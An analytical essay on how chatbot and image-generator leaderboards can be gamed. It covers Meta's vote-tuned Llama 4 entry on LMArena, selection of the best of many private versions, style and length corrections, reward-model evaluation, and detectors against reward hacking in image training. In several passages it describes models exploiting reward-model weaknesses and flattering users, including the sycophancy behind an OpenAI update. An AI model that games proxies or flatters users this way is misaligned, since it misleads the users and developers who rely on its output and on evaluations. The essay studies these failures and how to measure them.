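In April 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on the LMArena leaderboard, where it ranked second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users noticed that the public release of Llama 4 Maverick lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style. AINews reported that the public version later ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

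Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta described it as a version optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. The model's name also included the word "experimental".

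The dispute was mainly about disclosure, but the gap between the two versions also shows how much tuning for votes can achieve. In the published contests, the experimental model consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The rankings alone don't establish that its answers were less accurate than the public version's. Voters may have chosen it because it was more pleasant to talk to, which is an advantage in a chatbot. But a developer who wanted a model to write reliable code would have learned little from its second-place ranking.

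### Picking the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found 27 private Meta models on the leaderboard in the month before the Llama 4 release. If a company publishes only the best of many scores, that score will tend to be too high, because of the selection effect described earlier.

Two experiments on the live site illustrate this. In the first, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. In the second, they entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them.

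Arena correctly replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores were not evidence of a real difference. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. But a company can exploit such chance differences by testing many versions. If it entered 27 identical models with margins of 21 points, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average.

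The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it but gave inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Arena ran the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had models on it.

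New votes correct for luck but not for qualities that voters consistently overrate, such as a confident tone. Arena's argument that any substantial gain must come from real improvements to the model is true only if "improvement" means whatever makes voters choose a model more often. The two Llama 4 versions show why that definition is disputed.

Companies can also train on the prompts and votes they collect from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show how many human votes the training would have won. But it suggests that a model can get much better at Arena-style questions without improving much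 in general.

### Correcting for length and tone

Arena had tried to separate style from substance even before the Llama 4 dispute. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model. For length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz), where z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B).

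β is a model's strength after accounting for length, and γ is the effect of length on votes. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra words matter more when the answers are short. For answers of 40 and 20 words, z is 0.33, but for answers of 520 and 500 words it is only 0.02. The researchers added similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), on a similar voting site run by Scale AI, describes corrections for length, formatting and how long answers take to load.

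In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone. An AI model classified each answer's tone from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, or by about half a JND. Tone may not explain this whole advantage, because stronger models may also be more cheerful. In the full statistical model, a very positive tone had only about an eighth of the effect of length, and emoji had almost none. The experimental Llama 4 model fell in the corrected ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

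These corrections are useful for finding models that rely heavily on presentation, but they have two weaknesses. First, they can penalise good answers. An answer that explains each step of a calculation is longer than one that gives only the result, but it may also be better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say randomised trials would be needed to measure the true effect of length. Second, they correct only for features that somebody has thought to measure, so an invented statistic in a short, plain sentence would still win votes.

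### Predicting votes or checking answers

If votes are so sensitive to style, a developer might prefer to choose a reward model by how well it recognises correct answers. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared the two approaches in a study known as PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations. They tested reward models in two ways:

- **Human preference:** how often the reward model agreed with people's choices in 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena.
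- **Correctness:** how well it told right answers from wrong ones on benchmarks for mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge and following instructions.

They then trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, each with a different reward model. For each of 8,000 prompts, the language model generated 16 answers, and the training used the one the reward model scored highest, along with a lower-scoring one for contrast. Everything else about the training was the same. The researchers entered the nine copies in Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes on these and a few comparison models over six days.

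Agreement with human preferences predicted the final scores better than correctness did, with a correlation of 0.77. Correctness averaged over all the benchmarks was also a good predictor. Scores on the standard benchmark RewardBench were negatively correlated with the final scores. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original Llama model, although the differences were within the margin of error.

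This is good evidence that a reward model that predicts Arena votes will help a developer win Arena votes. It is much weaker evidence about which reward model produces the more truthful or capable system, because success was also measured by Arena votes. When Frick and colleagues used scores corrected for style, the correlations with human preference fell slightly, while those with correctness did not change. The sample also included only nine reward models. At that size, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the ranking of the two approaches could easily change in a larger study.

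The training method may also have favoured human preference. The language models learned from a fixed set of their own earlier answers, which gave them fewer chances to find and exploit errors in the reward model. Frick and colleagues say that measures of correctness may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation.

Their data also show how votes treat length, because they included a dummy reward model that simply scores wordier answers higher. Excluding ties, it agreed with between 54% and 67% of votes in each of eight languages, including Chinese, Russian and Spanish. But on a separate set of pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, it picked the correct one only 46% of the time, and only 31% for programming. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it makes it harder to argue that voters favour long answers simply because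 they are more often right.

Arena's votes clearly contain some information about what people value, although some critics dismiss them altogether. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has a commercial interest in the matter, analysed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If this were typical, the votes would be little better than random. But in PPE, the best AI judges agreed with about 68% of the decided votes, compared with the roughly 50% expected if votes were random. Some of that agreement may come from a shared bias towards long answers.

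### Whether the votes or the reward model missed the faults

Image reward models may miss visible faults because voters don't penalize those faults or because the models don't learn from the votes. Either could explain why the reward model HPS did barely better than chance on Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of sound and faulty images. Its training votes may also have rarely compared a sound image with a similar faulty one, which would have given it little chance to learn the difference.

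ImageReward, another reward model trained on human preferences, reached 68% accuracy on the same pairs, compared with 53% for HPS. It scored the sound image higher in 133 pairs and lower in 62, with seven ties. A model can therefore learn something about these faults from human preferences, which suggests that at least part of the problem lay with HPS or its training set. But ImageReward differs from HPS in both its design and the votes it learned from, so the comparison does not show which difference explains the better result.

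Hong and colleagues then built a detector called ArtifactReward from a general-purpose AI model that can read images. They used about 200 example images to improve the wording of one question, which asked whether an image contained unrealistic faults. The detector scored 80% on the same pairs. They had changed only the question, so the underlying model could already detect many of the faults. This suggests that a reward model can miss a fault because it wasn't asked to look for one, much as human raters do.

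Some evidence also suggests that a preference for attractive pictures can outweigh faults. An image generator trained on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours. When the researchers added ArtifactReward to the training, an AI judge's average score for realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but its score for beauty fell from 0.61 to 0.55. If voters make the same trade-off, a colourful picture with a deformed hand could beat a duller one without faults.

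The 202 labels record which image is faulty, not which one people prefer. A developer could measure preference by showing the same pairs to new raters and asking which image they like better. If 90% chose the image without the fault, the problem would lie mainly with HPS or its training set. If only 55% did, ordinary preference votes would be a poor source of ground truth for these faults, and collecting millions more would not help much.

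### Training on five million votes

Arena had far more votes. Ban and colleagues used about 5 million of them for their reward model, covering more than 100 image generators over 14 months, after removing careless voters.

The evidence that images got worse when the researchers trained on this reward alone came from an AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash. It compared the new model's images with those of the original model, FLUX.2-dev. At best, the new model won 50.7% of comparisons. Its images remained at least as attractive as the originals but left out more and more of what the prompt asked for. Ban and colleagues' explanation is that a single overall score lets a model make up for missing content with beauty.

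This could be a fault in the reward model or in the votes behind it. A person who sees two pictures of a crowded market may well choose the prettier one without checking whether both include the requested green umbrella. To tell which was at fault, the researchers would have needed people to vote on images from the later stages of this training. If people still preferred those images, the reward model would have been predicting votes correctly.

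The researchers' detectors for garbled text and unwanted photographic realism, described earlier, work by cancelling any preference reward that a hacked image has earned. If z is the image's preference reward relative to the average, and v is 1 when a detector finds a hack and 0 otherwise, the adjusted reward is

z − v × max(z, 0).

An image with a z of 1.5, well above average, drops to zero if it contains garbled text, while an image with a z of −0.5 stays at −0.5 with or without the fault. A model gets no extra reward for satisfying a detector, so training does not favor images that merely fool one. This worked better than adding a bonus for passing the detectors. According to the AI judge, the model trained with the cancelling rule beat the original in 63% of comparisons, and the model trained with the bonus did so in 53%.

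In the final test, a blind vote on Arena's leaderboard, the original model scored 1132.8, a model trained without the detectors scored 1190.3, and the final model scored 1202.1. Training without the detectors therefore produced most of the 69-point gain reported earlier. The last 12 points are within the margin of error. They could also come from blending, because the final model blends a model trained without the detectors with one trained with them, and blending two models can improve results by itself.

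The vote is therefore good evidence that the whole method produces images people prefer, but it is poor evidence of whether the detectors stopped the hacks. Counting the hacks in each model's images would have been a more direct test. The AI judge's comparisons weakly suggest that the detectors helped, since the model trained with them won more often because of clean text (9% of its wins, against 3%). But its overall win rate was no higher, so removing these hacks may have made little difference to the judge's preferences.

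### When the voters are also the goal

The final test is partly circular, because its voters came from the same leaderboard as the training votes and prompts and may overlook the same faults. A defender of the method could reply that the test is not circular, because the method aims to please these voters. They wrote their own prompts and did not know which model had made which image. They also judged new images, so a model that had only found a weakness in the reward model would have lost. For questions of taste, such as which of two sunsets looks better, the people who want the picture are arguably the best judges.

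This reply is convincing on matters of taste, but less so for requirements that a voter can state yet may forget to check. Ban and colleagues added separate rewards for following the prompt because they did not think votes captured it well enough. So by their own account, winning votes was only part of the goal, and votes cannot be the only test of the rest.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that the improvement is specific to Arena's voters. GPT-5.4, an AI judge from a different company than the main judge, Gemini, preferred the final model's images in 57% of comparisons, close to the 60% implied by the human vote. Gemini preferred them in 66%, but its verdict is less independent because Gemini models had also written the checklists used in training. On 791 prompts from outside Arena, the final model won 60% of comparisons. However, AI judges can have the same weaknesses as people, and none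 of these figures measures how often the images contain a particular fault.

### The limits of watching live systems

Live systems collect more votes than any laboratory could pay for, and the votes come from people with real requests, but these open requests have no known right answers. When a user picks one of two answers about a medical symptom, Arena records the choice but cannot tell whether the chosen answer was correct. It therefore cannot calculate a false approval rate like the one in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Arena could mix in questions with known answers, though users might judge answers to these differently from answers to their own questions.

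The voters also choose themselves. Anyone can visit Arena, but few people do, and those who enjoy comparing chatbots may have unusual tastes. ChatGPT users likewise choose whether to give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users like a flattering answer and 600 dislike it. If 10% of the first group and 4% of the second rate it, OpenAI will receive 40 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down. The answer will appear to have 63% approval even though most users dislike it, and collecting more ratings would make that figure more precise without correcting the bias.

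Companies also tend to change several things at once. OpenAI changed its use of feedback, memory and data in a single update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs signal contributed to the sycophancy, and OpenAI itself offered only an early assessment. An A/B test of the whole update against the old model shows which one users prefer, but not why. Frick and colleagues also relied on live votes, but they changed only the reward model between their nine systems, so they could attribute the differences in score to it. A developer who suspects that a particular reward causes hacking could likewise train one model with it and one without, then enter both in the same blind vote.
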